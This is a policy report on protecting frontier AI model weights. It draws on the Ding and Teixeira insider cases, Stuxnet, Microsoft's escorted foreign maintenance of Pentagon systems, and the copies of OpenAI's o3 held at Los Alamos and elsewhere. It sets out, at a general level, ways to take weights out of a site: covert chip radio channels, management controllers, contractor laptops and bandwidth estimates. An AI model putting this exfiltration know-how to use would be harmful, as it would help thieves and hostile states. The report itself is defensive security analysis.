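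According to the indictment, Ding began on May 21, 2022, by copying text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop. He then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2, 2023, he had uploaded more than 1,000 files, or about three a day.

Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese startup offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop software for training large AI models, and he did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

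Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google didn't find his earlier uploads until about December 29, when it searched its records of his network activity after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload.

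Google also checked its camera footage and found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance on three days that December to make it look as though he was at work. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the colleague as an intern.

Ding's signed statement did little to protect the files. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26. He must therefore have downloaded them after signing. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

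The files described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding could not have taken a frontier model's weights by pasting them into a notes application. Uploading two terabytes of weights over the same period would have meant sending almost 6 gigabytes a day, which Google would have had a better chance of noticing. He would also have needed access to the weights, and the indictment does not accuse him of taking any.

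### The verdict and the sentence

The case grew as investigators learned more. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) listed four counts of trade secret theft and mentioned more than 500 files. The 2025 version listed seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyer argued at trial that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on August 20 the judge threw out part of the conviction. The judge upheld the theft counts but ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended,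 while copying the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government.

On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for such a serious theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

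### How Teixeira leaked from a guarded base

Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. He was a support technician, not an intelligence analyst, but he needed a clearance to work on the unit's systems, and they let him read far more than his job required.

From 2022 he shared classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat service Discord. At first he typed out what he had read. Later he printed documents, took them home and photographed them. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. He pleaded guilty to six counts under the Espionage Act, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

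His supervisors had several warnings about him, but he kept his access throughout. Court filings show that in September 2022 a colleague saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and superiors told him to stop. In October, after he asked unusually specific questions at a briefing, they ordered him to stop digging into intelligence. Early in 2023 another colleague saw him reading material unrelated to his work.

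The Air Force Inspector General held Teixeira mainly responsible but also criticized those around him. Some colleagues knew of up to four suspicious incidents, and a few deliberately withheld details because they feared security officials would overreact. The Inspector General concluded that if any of those few had reported everything, the leaks would probably have ended several months earlier. On the night shift, people could work unsupervised for hours, and nobody controlled what they printed. The unit had also encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand the purpose of their work. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

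Teixeira's sentence was about 15 times as long as Ding's, partly because he had leaked national defense secrets. A tenant's model weights would normally be commercial property even on federal land such as a military base, so someone who stole them would probably face the same trade secret law as Ding rather than the heavier penalties for leaking defense secrets.

### What each control would have changed

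The table applies six common controls to the two cases. The answers are judgments about what would probably have happened.

| Control | Ding | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | No effect, since he was an employee | No effect, since he worked on the base |
| Badge check | A guard comparing faces with photos would have exposed the borrowed badge, but only after most of the uploads | No effect, since his badge was valid |
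| Clearance | Would probably have kept him out of the job, as he was not a US citizen | He had one |
| Ban on personal devices | No effect, since he used a company laptop | Little effect, since he carried out paper; exit searches might have caught him |
| Monitoring | Could have caught him in 2022 if someone had examined his uploads | Could have caught him if someone had reviewed his searches and printing |
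| Two-person rule | Would have helped if copying sensitive files needed a second person's approval | Would have made it much harder to print and remove documents at night |

Monitoring and the two-person rule are the only controls that could plausibly have stopped both men while they were stealing, and neither requires secure government land. These controls work only if people take them seriously. Google had the records but did not search them in time, and witnesses in the Guard unit kept quiet. The two-person rule can also fail because the second person is too obliging, like the colleague who scanned Ding's badge.

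The two cases show that a guarded site with cleared staff can miss a leak for as long as an ordinary company can. Two cases are too few to show how often insiders steal or how often these controls work, and insiders who are never caught don't appear in court records.

### Who can reach the weights

A secure site controls construction and maintenance crews better than any other group. Builders usually finish before the weights arrive, so the main danger is that they leave something behind, such as a hidden device or a weak point in a wall. Gate searches and inspections of the finished building address this. Maintenance workers enter while the data center is running, but someone can escort them because their visits are short and they don't need to log in to the servers.

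The site's own technicians are harder to escort because they work beside the machines every day. Like Teixeira, they keep the equipment running and have no need to read what is on it. Confidential computing and a second person to watch for tampering can help. The site's vetting can also help, although Savannah River's badge rules don't require a clearance.

The developer's researchers may train and test a model from an office in San Francisco and never visit the site in South Carolina or Tennessee where the chips are. A researcher with permission to read the weights can start copying them from that office, and the guards at the data center would see nothing. Even if the government vetted every technician, an attacker could recruit a researcher instead. In the cheapest-route test, if recruiting a technician or a researcher costs 8 and the site raises the cost for technicians to 30, the attacker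 can still recruit a researcher for 8.

Thiergart and colleagues close this gap in their draft by allowing a remote office to connect to the protected network only if it meets the same physical requirements as the data center. A federal lease that covers only the data center would leave the office's security to the developer.

### Why the number of people matters

RAND's Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that no head of a frontier AI company could name 50 employees and be 98% sure of each one. Even if someone could, and all 50 employees could read the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

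The table extends Nevo's example by showing the effects of better vetting, which halves each person's chance of being willing to steal, and of a rule that requires two people to make any copy.

| People with access | Chance that each is willing to steal | Chance of a leak if one can act alone | Chance of a leak if it takes two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 64% | 26% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% | 9% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 1.6% |
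| 10 | 1% | 10% | 0.4% |

Cutting access from 50 people to 10 reduces insider risk more than halving the risk from each person does, and a developer can do it without government help. The two-person rule reduces risk even more in the smaller group.

The last column assumes that any two willing thieves would find each other, which overstates the danger. It also assumes that people decide independently, which understates the danger because an intelligence service could recruit two people on purpose. The 2% is Nevo's illustration rather than a measurement.

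### What the government can add to vetting

A company can check references, employment history and public court records. Government investigators can also consult intelligence files and other records closed to employers, and an applicant who lies to them commits a crime. The government can keep checking people after granting them a security clearance, which matters because people change. Ding had worked at Google for three years before the first upload that prosecutors described.

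Thiergart and colleagues try to design screening that is as close to a security clearance as a private company can get. Under their draft, the company sorts staff into five tiers and has everyone complete a disclosure form modeled on the government's own. It then checks the answers against sources it can lawfully use. For the most sensitive jobs, it also interviews the employees and speaks to their references. It screens every employee again after 13 to 18 months, depending on the tier.

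They still call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it is good enough for SL5. If it isn't, they suggest classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, or new legal powers. A company could use any of these on private land. A federal landlord might arrange them more easily, since it already runs a clearance system for its own staff, but the published lease terms do not include this.

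Teixeira's case is a reason to be cautious about how much protection a clearance adds. He received a top secret clearance even though, according to prosecutors, his high school had suspended him over remarks about weapons and violence. The Inspector General found that his unit may not have known about concerns from the clearance investigation, and might have acted faster on the later warnings if it had known. A clearance is most useful when the people who work with an employee know what the investigators found.

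One leaker among the very many people with clearances is weak evidence of how often vetting fails. Government vetting would probably lower the risk from each person, perhaps substantially, but no public evidence shows by how much for AI companies.

### The cost in hiring

The government normally grants clearances only to US citizens. Ding had become a lawful permanent resident in 2021, Mint reports, so a citizenship rule would have excluded him. It would also exclude many honest researchers, because AI companies in the United States recruit heavily from abroad. Some of those researchers would go to competitors, including foreign ones. Eligible applicants may wait months for a decision.

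A developer has to weigh that loss against the risk that a foreign government will pressure its citizens abroad or their families at home. The risk is real, but citizenship is a crude test for it. Teixeira was an American who leaked to friends online, and a foreign service can bribe or blackmail an American too.

The burden of requiring clearances depends mostly on how many jobs need one. If only ten people can copy the weights, a developer could require clearances for those ten and let everyone else use the model through software that doesn't give them access to the weights. Some research, such as work on how a model functions internally, requires direct access, so the developer would have to run those experiments through the cleared staff or do without some of them. That would be much less of a burden than requiring a clearance for the whole research team.

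### Secrets that fit in a head

A small group of custodians can guard the weights because most employees never need the files. Researchers do need to know the techniques behind the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these techniques "algorithmic insights", a term that covers new model designs, training methods and ways to run a trained model more efficiently. They cite research showing that from 2012 to 2023, improved algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

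Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. But using the technique requires chips, data and skilled engineers. A criminal group might only be able to sell a stolen training method, whereas a foreign AI company could use it immediately.

The RAND researchers consulted 20 experts for their 2026 framework and compiled 44 attack vectors. Most come from the 2024 list of attacks on model weights. The six new ones include coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, and getting information from former employees. The experts considered human intelligence, meaning attacks that work through people, the most important category. They also judged that even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

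The framework's five levels follow the same scheme as RAND's levels for weights.

| Level | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | Private copies of AI systems for internal testing; intrusion detection |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Formal compartments, each with its own list of authorized people; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring for insider threats |
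| 4 | Air-gapped networks; remote work only from approved locations; strict rules on foreign travel; searches on leaving |
| 5 | Clearances or equivalent vetting; no remote work; nobody in more than one of the top compartments; living quarters on site |

The central idea is to compartmentalize the research so that each researcher knows only one part of the method, and a single thief or careless talker can't give away all of it. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so strict compartments slow their work. The experts disagreed about whether the protection was worth the delay. They also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Most from the intelligence community considered these essential, while some traditional cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money.

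A data center's defenses protect files much better than ideas. If a limit on outbound data were so strict that copying two terabytes took a year, a 500-word description of a new training method, at about 3,000 bytes, would still get through in a twentieth of a second. A thief may not need the connection at all, because the researchers who know the method go home in the evening, attend conferences and change jobs.

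A secure site can protect ideas if the researchers work there under the rules of the higher levels. The current federal offers are for data centers and power plants, and researchers could use the data centers from offices elsewhere. Even if an operator stopped every unauthorized upload, staff who left would take what they remember with them. By November 2023 Ding had worked on Google's systems for more than four years, and a document he sent to Zhisuan's chat group began its pitch with "we have experience", according to the Department of Justice.

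## Supply chains and outside maintenance, from Natanz to the Pentagon's cloud

An attack can also enter a guarded site through the suppliers who deliver its equipment or the outside engineers who visit or log in to maintain it. If an attacker has already compromised one of them, the guards will let the attack in. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. More recently, engineers in China helped maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for almost a decade.

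### How Stuxnet got into Natanz

The uranium enrichment plant at Natanz was guarded, and its control systems had no direct connection to the internet. Its centrifuges spin gas at very high speed. Industrial controllers, which are small computers without a screen or keyboard, run the valves and motors. Engineers program these controllers from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops plugged in on site.

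Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, concludes from the code that the attackers targeted the Natanz plant's contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's own. The contractors unknowingly carried infected laptops and USB sticks onto the site and connected them to its most critical systems, "unchallenged by any guards".

Someone uploaded the earliest known version of Stuxnet to a virus-scanning website in 2007, but nobody recognized it at the time. That version couldn't spread by itself, so a person had to install it on an engineer's computer or open an infected configuration file. The 2009 version copied itself over local networks and USB sticks, which Langner takes as a sign that the attackers had lost direct access to the right people's computers. It also carried stolen digital certificates, so Windows accepted it as legitimate software.

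Stuxnet's code shows how it could spread, but not who brought it into Natanz or whether that person knew they were carrying it.

### What it did and what remains disputed

Stuxnet contained two attacks on the centrifuges. The first closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside them, while replaying 21 seconds of earlier sensor readings in a loop so that the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. The second raised the centrifuges' speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them to 120 and then brought them back up, through speeds at which the rotors vibrate and can break.

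How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakages would explain, and says Stuxnet could be the cause. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers the code infected and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause. He estimates that Stuxnet delayed the Iranian program by two years. He thinks the attackers meant to wear the machines out gradually, since Iran had thousands of spares.

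Langner also thinks contractors carried Stuxnet out of Natanz to their other clients, just as they had carried it in. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape and infect about 100,000 computers around the world. He names the CIA and the US Energy Department, now the prospective landlord at Oak Ridge, as potential suspects behind Stuxnet.

### A thief also has to get the data out

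Stuxnet was built for sabotage, which it could complete without sending data back to the attackers. In August 2010, Iran's telecommunications provider cut off the servers they used to monitor and change the code. The attackers lost all remote control, but Stuxnet kept working, as they had designed it to. Software that copies model weights, by contrast, is useless to an attacker until the files leave the building.

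Stuxnet sent back the names and network addresses of infected computers, with some details of their configuration. A laptop that had been inside a closed site could send out this information the next time its owner went online. A thief could get model weights out the same way, but the files would be far larger. If malware hid 50 gigabytes on a contractor's laptop at each visit, two terabytes would take 40 visits, while an encryption key would take only one. The operator can close this route by lending contractors laptops and storage devices that never leave the site.

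A chip that has been tampered with might transmit the weights itself. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) describes a hidden circuit that reads weights from a chip's memory and leaks them through the chip's radio. At one megabit per second, leaking a trillion 16-bit weights would take about six months. The attack needs a chip with a radio, which data center accelerators (the specialized chips that run AI models) normally lack. Operators also spread a frontier model over many chips, so the thief would have to tamper with enough of them to collect every part.

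An isolated site still has to receive updates. RAND's design for highly secure data centers uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. An inbound-only diode would not keep out something like Stuxnet, but it would stop the weights from leaving by that link. A data center that serves customers also has to send answers out, and a tampered component may be able to use that outbound connection, as the SolarWinds backdoor did.

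### Engineers in China, escorts in the United States

The Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive cloud data to be a US citizen, a US national or a permanent resident. Microsoft, one of its main cloud suppliers, maintains its products with engineers around the world. In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica revealed how the company had reconciled the two, using "digital escorts". The work went as follows:

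1. An engineer in China filed a request to work on a problem in the government's cloud.
2. An escort in the United States, who had a security clearance, picked up the request.
3. The two met in an online call, and the engineer sent the escort the necessary commands.
4. The escort entered the commands into the government's system.

The engineer never had direct access to the system. Microsoft used escorts for the most sensitive data below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

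The arrangement depended on escorts noticing a harmful command, and many could not. Insight Global, a Microsoft contractor, advertised the job starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". Insight Global's team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not recognize a malicious program named like a routine repair.

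More training would have had limited benefit, because the repairs varied too widely for one person to learn them all. Someone able to judge every command could also do much of the repair work, and Microsoft had created the escort role to avoid hiring such people. Indy Crowley, who presented the company's plans to federal officials, said the officials had suggested having US citizens maintain the cloud. He thought the labor costs would be prohibitive.

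Under government guidance, escorts for maintenance inside restricted offices already had to be technically qualified as well as security-cleared. Microsoft's escorts for online maintenance had clearances but often lacked the technical expertise.

Microsoft said that it trained the escorts and had other safeguards, including automated code checks and a US employee who reviewed requests. Another former executive pointed to Microsoft's logs of system activity. These measures may catch some attacks, but logs mostly help investigators after the damage is done. ProPublica did not establish that any of the engineers had spied or planted malicious code. In a July 2026 podcast, it reported that the Pentagon would not comment on whether its own investigation had found anything.

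### What Microsoft and the Pentagon changed

Within days of the first article, Microsoft announced that it had stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems. ProPublica reported that in August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "letter of concern" to the company, an investigation and an outside audit. He said Microsoft had designed the program to comply with contracting rules, but that the program exposed the department to unacceptable risk. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement, but the security plan it gave the department in 2025 did not mention China or foreign engineers, according to a copy ProPublica obtained.

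The department rewrote its requirements that September. Cloud companies may now use only staff from "non-adversarial countries", and escorts must understand the technology they are giving access to, ProPublica reported. Logs must identify the escort and the person being escorted, their countries of origin and the commands they ran. In December President Trump signed a law that bars people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems and requires yearly briefings to Congress on how well the controls work, according to ProPublica. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes the ban as applying to citizens of those countries, which would cover some people who live elsewhere.

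Engineers in other countries may still do the work under escort, so for them the rule on escorts' technical skill is the more important change. It is harder to enforce than a nationality rule because someone has to test the escorts.

### What passes the gate of an AI data center

An AI data center takes in far more outside equipment than a centrifuge plant's control room, and replaces it more often. The table lists the main types. The servicing column describes common practice, which varies between sites.

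| What arrives | Who makes it | Who services it | Possible use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Designers such as Nvidia; manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan; memory makers such as Micron | The operator's technicians, with help from the maker | A hidden circuit that reads the weights |
| Servers | Assemblers, using parts from many vendors | The operator's or assembler's technicians | An extra device on the circuit board |
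| Network equipment | Companies in several countries, including China | Network staff and vendors, often remotely | Copying traffic or opening a way out |
| Management controllers | Specialized chip and software companies | Administrators, over a separate network | Control of many servers at once |
| Firmware updates | The vendor of each component | The operator installs them after a download or from a storage device | New malicious code in hardware that passed inspection |
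| Cooling and power equipment | Companies in many countries, with China a major source of power equipment | Specialist contractors, on site or remotely | Mainly sabotage; a way into the computers if the networks connect |

Eclypsium, which sells hardware security, notes that one AI server can contain components from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware (the basic software built into a component). The company has an interest in stressing the danger, but an operator that wanted to check everything in such a server would have to question dozens of suppliers.

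The management controllers deserve the most attention as a route for theft. Each is a small computer inside a server that lets administrators restart the machine or replace its software remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of these controllers, or of the systems that manage firmware, can spread across a whole cluster. IAPS lists three ways to move weights out: the management network, the main network, and covert channels. If a vendor's engineer asked an escort to paste in a command that updated every controller, one mistake by the escort could affect thousands of servers.

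Cooling and power equipment is a better target for sabotage, and Stuxnet is the closest model. Langner expects imitators to choose civilian infrastructure because much of it runs on standard products from a handful of vendors. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. The report that TIME cites redacts the details, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

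The perimeter's security also depends on outside suppliers, because whoever services the badge readers may be able to authorize a new badge. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* lists access control systems, along with cooling and fire suppression, as overlooked targets.

### The case against Chinese components

After consulting 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, IAPS found that AI data centers depend on some components made in China, which gives China lasting opportunities to tamper with them and a way to cut off supplies. It considers these components especially risky but says products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable. Attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems as well as computer hardware. IAPS wants the Commerce Department to map the supply chains and then discourage Chinese sourcing through regulations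 and export licenses.

The dependence is clearest in electrical equipment. Carnegie Mellon University says China dominates much of the hardware and software that the expanding power grid needs. A report cited by TIME predicts that China will delay shipments of generators, transformers and other parts if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. Such delays would stop a data center from opening or recovering, but a transformer gives a thief little help unless its controls connect to the computer network.

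Optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back where fiber-optic cables connect to equipment, are closer to the weights. In August 2026 the Trump administration was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese-made transceivers for US data centers, according to OECD's *Trump Administration Plans Ban on Chinese Data Center Components* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. The summary mentions possible data theft, malware and disruption, but no transceiver found to be compromised. If the servers encrypt their traffic before sending it, a tampered transceiver receives only encrypted data. A ban on new imports would leave transceivers that are already installed in place.

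The argument against Chinese parts rests on opportunity and motive, because there is no confirmed theft of model weights to cite. Those are good reasons for caution when a data center is a likely target of Chinese intelligence. But country of origin is only a rough guide to risk. SolarWinds was an American supplier, and Stuxnet attacked controllers from Siemens, a German company, by misusing their normal features.

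### What a federal site could add

A landlord agency could require its tenant to inspect everything on arrival. Thiergart and colleagues include physical inspection and tests for tampering and counterfeits in their draft standard, which private companies can follow on any site. Inspection works best when the changes are crude, such as an added part on a circuit board, and when the attacker has altered many items. Suppose a data center receives 100,000 chips and inspectors can recognize a tampered chip when they examine it. If 1,000 are bad, a random sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If only 10 are bad, even a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one.

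Inspectors may not recognize a change inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data center that rival countries would both have to trust. They would need confidence that no company in the chip supply chain, which includes Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a vulnerability. The paper suggests that gaining that confidence might take years of collaboration. Processors with openly published designs are easier to examine but much slower than the best AI chips. The paper also allows that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the chips are insecure.

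Firmware updates need a separate check because they arrive after the hardware has passed inspection. A digital signature shows who approved an update, but Stuxnet used stolen certificates and the SolarWinds backdoor came in the company's own signed updates. The operator can first test an update on an isolated machine, but the test could miss code that stays dormant at first, as the SolarWinds malware did for about two weeks, or that activates only under particular conditions, as Stuxnet's first attack did.

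Using approved suppliers is another possible requirement. Thiergart and colleagues recommend ranking components by how critical they are, keeping lists of qualified manufacturers, and passing security requirements down to the suppliers' own subcontractors. The Oak Ridge terms already include checks on the tenant's ownership and notice of some foreign equipment, though none of these measures depends on where the building is.

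Operators don't need federal land to use cleared technicians either. Microsoft's escorts had clearances and worked on a cloud that ran in Microsoft's data centers. Their case also shows that a clearance without technical skill is not enough. An operator would do better to refuse vendors remote access and have its own qualified engineers carry out sensitive maintenance, or at least approve each command.

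Government land could provide a shared checkpoint where trained staff search every delivery and visiting contractor. Sole use of a site also helps. A Lawfare article warns that in colocation, where several companies rent space in one building, an outsider can walk in and plant a device or alter hardware. A developer can avoid this risk on private land too, by renting or building a whole data center.

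Federal standards don't yet fill the gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), discusses supply-chain threats. But it leaves the supply chain itself, personnel, the site perimeter, power and cooling to a related initiative, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. A tenant that followed the draft would still have to find rules for deliveries and contractors elsewhere.

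Better checks on suppliers would make a guarded perimeter more useful. In the earlier cheapest-route example, moving to a federal site raised the attacker's lowest cost by only 10, because a supply-chain attack still cost 20. If the operator raised the cost of that attack to 40, the same move would add 20, and the cheapest routes would then be remote intrusion and insider recruitment, at 30 each.

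### What a large buyer can demand

There is a good argument that government backing could change what vendors offer. A small customer has to accept the hardware and maintenance terms that vendors set. A single large buyer, or a group of tenants with common requirements, would have more influence, especially while vendors are still designing their chips. Such a buyer or group could ask for firmware it can examine, a record of every subcontractor, and on-site repairs by qualified people.

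The Defense Department has shown how much a government customer can demand. Microsoft ended a practice it had followed for almost ten years within days of its exposure. The same defense law that restricts cloud access also gradually limits the department from buying computers and printers from manufacturers that China owns or controls, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Contractors already have to follow some NIST publications, so the drafts on AI data centers may also become conditions of sale.

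The department has this influence as a buyer, though, and used it on data centers that Microsoft owns. On the federal sites the government is mainly a landlord, and the tenant or its customer will choose and pay for the chips. The largest technology companies are already among the biggest buyers of this equipment and plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But they lack a strong enough reason to spend more on security because, as IAPS notes, they don't bear all the harm a breach would do to the country. The government could give them a reason by requiring supplier controls in a lease, or in a loan or purchase contract for a private site.

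New security features in chips take years to develop, so the first tenants will have to buy hardware that vendors have already designed. The lease therefore gives even a determined landlord more control over who inspects and services the hardware than over what is inside it.

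## OpenAI's models at Los Alamos and the copies held elsewhere

A landlord can influence who services the hardware in one building, but a developer usually keeps copies of a model in many. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model under armed escort to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. OpenAI also offered o3 to the public, so a thief could look for a copy somewhere less well guarded.

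### From the agreement to the locked briefcases

On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest o-series models on its supercomputer Venado. These reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. Scientists from NNSA's three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share them. The partners had not yet settled on a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* said the company would work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model".

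According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought o3's weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases. Carrying the weights by hand avoided sending them over a network, but it also shows how portable they are. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but a two-terabyte model, like the example used earlier, fits on a solid-state drive small enough for a coat pocket.

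The laboratory had always planned to move Venado to a classified network after a period of open research. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on May 8, described the move as under way. On August 28 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was running o3. If Vox is right that the move happened in August, the weights spent about three months on a machine scientists were still using for a wide range of research. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, but the published accounts don't explain how the laboratory protected the weights during those months.

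Scientists put questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. The laboratory plans to use Venado to study how plutonium ages and to make sure that guardrails against biological threats work, among other things. Some users are at Livermore, near San Francisco, so the closed network must extend far beyond Los Alamos. A user there should receive only the model's answers, not its files, but an intruder at any of the three laboratories would have a connection from which to try to reach those files.

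It is unclear whether Los Alamos has installed any OpenAI models newer than o3 on Venado. The August 2025 announcement named only o3, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month. Vox did not mention a newer model in April 2026, but the laboratory could have installed one without announcing it.

The laboratory is also getting new machines, partly because moving Venado cut off several unclassified research projects. NNSA (2026) presented plans for two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, in July 2026. Vox had expected both that summer, but *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) gives 2027 and 2028 for full deployment. A first version of Mission, called Starlight, was due in 2026, according to *Лаборатория Лос-Аламоса начала испытания чипов от Nvidia перед запуском новых суперкомпьютеров* (2026). Of Mission and Vision, one is for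 weapons research and the other for less sensitive work, so future models at Los Alamos may not all get the same protection.

### What the laboratory's copy protects

The main benefit of installing the model's weights on the laboratory's classified network is that scientists can apply the model to secret material without sending that material to OpenAI. A weapons designer's question could itself be classified, and so could the data needed to answer it. That data could include records of the more than 1,000 nuclear tests the United States carried out between 1945 and 1992, which the laboratory uses to study weapons without exploding them.

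The installation also protects that one copy of the weights. A remote intruder would have to get into a closed network, and a burglar into a guarded nuclear laboratory. The staff who run Venado are a new group of potential insider threats, though they work under the government's security rules.

Other copies of o3 had no such protection. In the same month that the briefcases arrived, someone used o3 to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run. Lisa Thiergart, a co-author of the draft SL5 standard, mentioned the discovery in her May 2025 talk *Security* and estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, though a few were ahead and some well behind. If OpenAI was typical, the copies serving the public had defenses meant to stop a capable hacker rather than a foreign intelligence service.

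Los Alamos therefore gained a well-guarded copy of o3, while the copies at less secure sites stayed where they were. That slightly increased the chance that someone would steal a copy, because every extra one is another target. A secure site reduces the overall risk only when it replaces a weaker site or makes the weaker site's copies unnecessary.

Under its later agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI would serve the department's classified network only through the cloud, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026). OpenAI keeps control of the model's safeguards, can update them, and keeps its own cleared staff involved. This gives it more say over how the department uses the model than it would have after handing over a drive. But a cloud that serves a classified network normally has to be separate from the public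 one, so it probably needs another copy of the weights.

### Where a developer keeps the weights

A popular model needs more chips than one data center can easily supply, so developers run copies of it in many data centers to serve users, a practice called distributed inference. This also puts the model closer to them and keeps the service running when a site fails.

The table shows where copies of a frontier model are likely to be. Practice varies between developers, and few of them publish details.

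| Place | Why a copy is there | Who may be able to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Saved versions, called checkpoints, let training resume after a failure | Training staff; administrators of the cluster |
| Backups | To replace lost or damaged files | Storage administrators |
| Research machines | Testing, further training and studies of how the model works | Researchers |
| Developer's own serving sites | To answer users of its apps and its programming interface (API) | Staff who run the service; data center technicians |
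| Partner clouds | To serve the cloud company's customers | The partner's administrators, unless encryption keeps them out |
| Closed government systems | To work on data that can't leave | The agency's administrators |

A single serving site may hold hundreds of working copies. If 16 chips hold one copy, a site with 16,000 chips can hold 1,000. The extra copies add little risk if the same controls protect them all, so counting sites makes more sense than counting copies. The files at a serving site may also be smaller than the originals, because developers often store each weight less precisely to save memory. Storing a trillion weights at one byte each instead of two shrinks the model from two terabytes to one and halves the time a thief needs to send it out.

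GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly a model can spread. OpenAI began releasing it on September 3, 2026, and said that after a limited start it would offer the model to paying ChatGPT users and through its own API, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Amazon's Bedrock service. Customers could then reach the same model through three companies.

These sales channels don't show where the weights are stored. Amazon, for example, could run Astra on its own servers or pass requests on to servers that OpenAI controls. Even if Amazon runs the model, OpenAI might hold the keys that decrypt the weights. OpenAI has not published a list of the sites that hold Astra or said which companies' administrators could read the weights. Outsiders can't tell whether there are closer to three sites or fifty, or whether the least secure one belongs to OpenAI, a partner or a contractor.

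### What happens to the risk with 20 sites

Suppose a model's weights are stored at 20 sites, and each site independently has a 2% chance of a theft in any year. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The chance of no thefts that year is 0.98²⁰, or 66.8%, so the chance of at least one is 33.2%.

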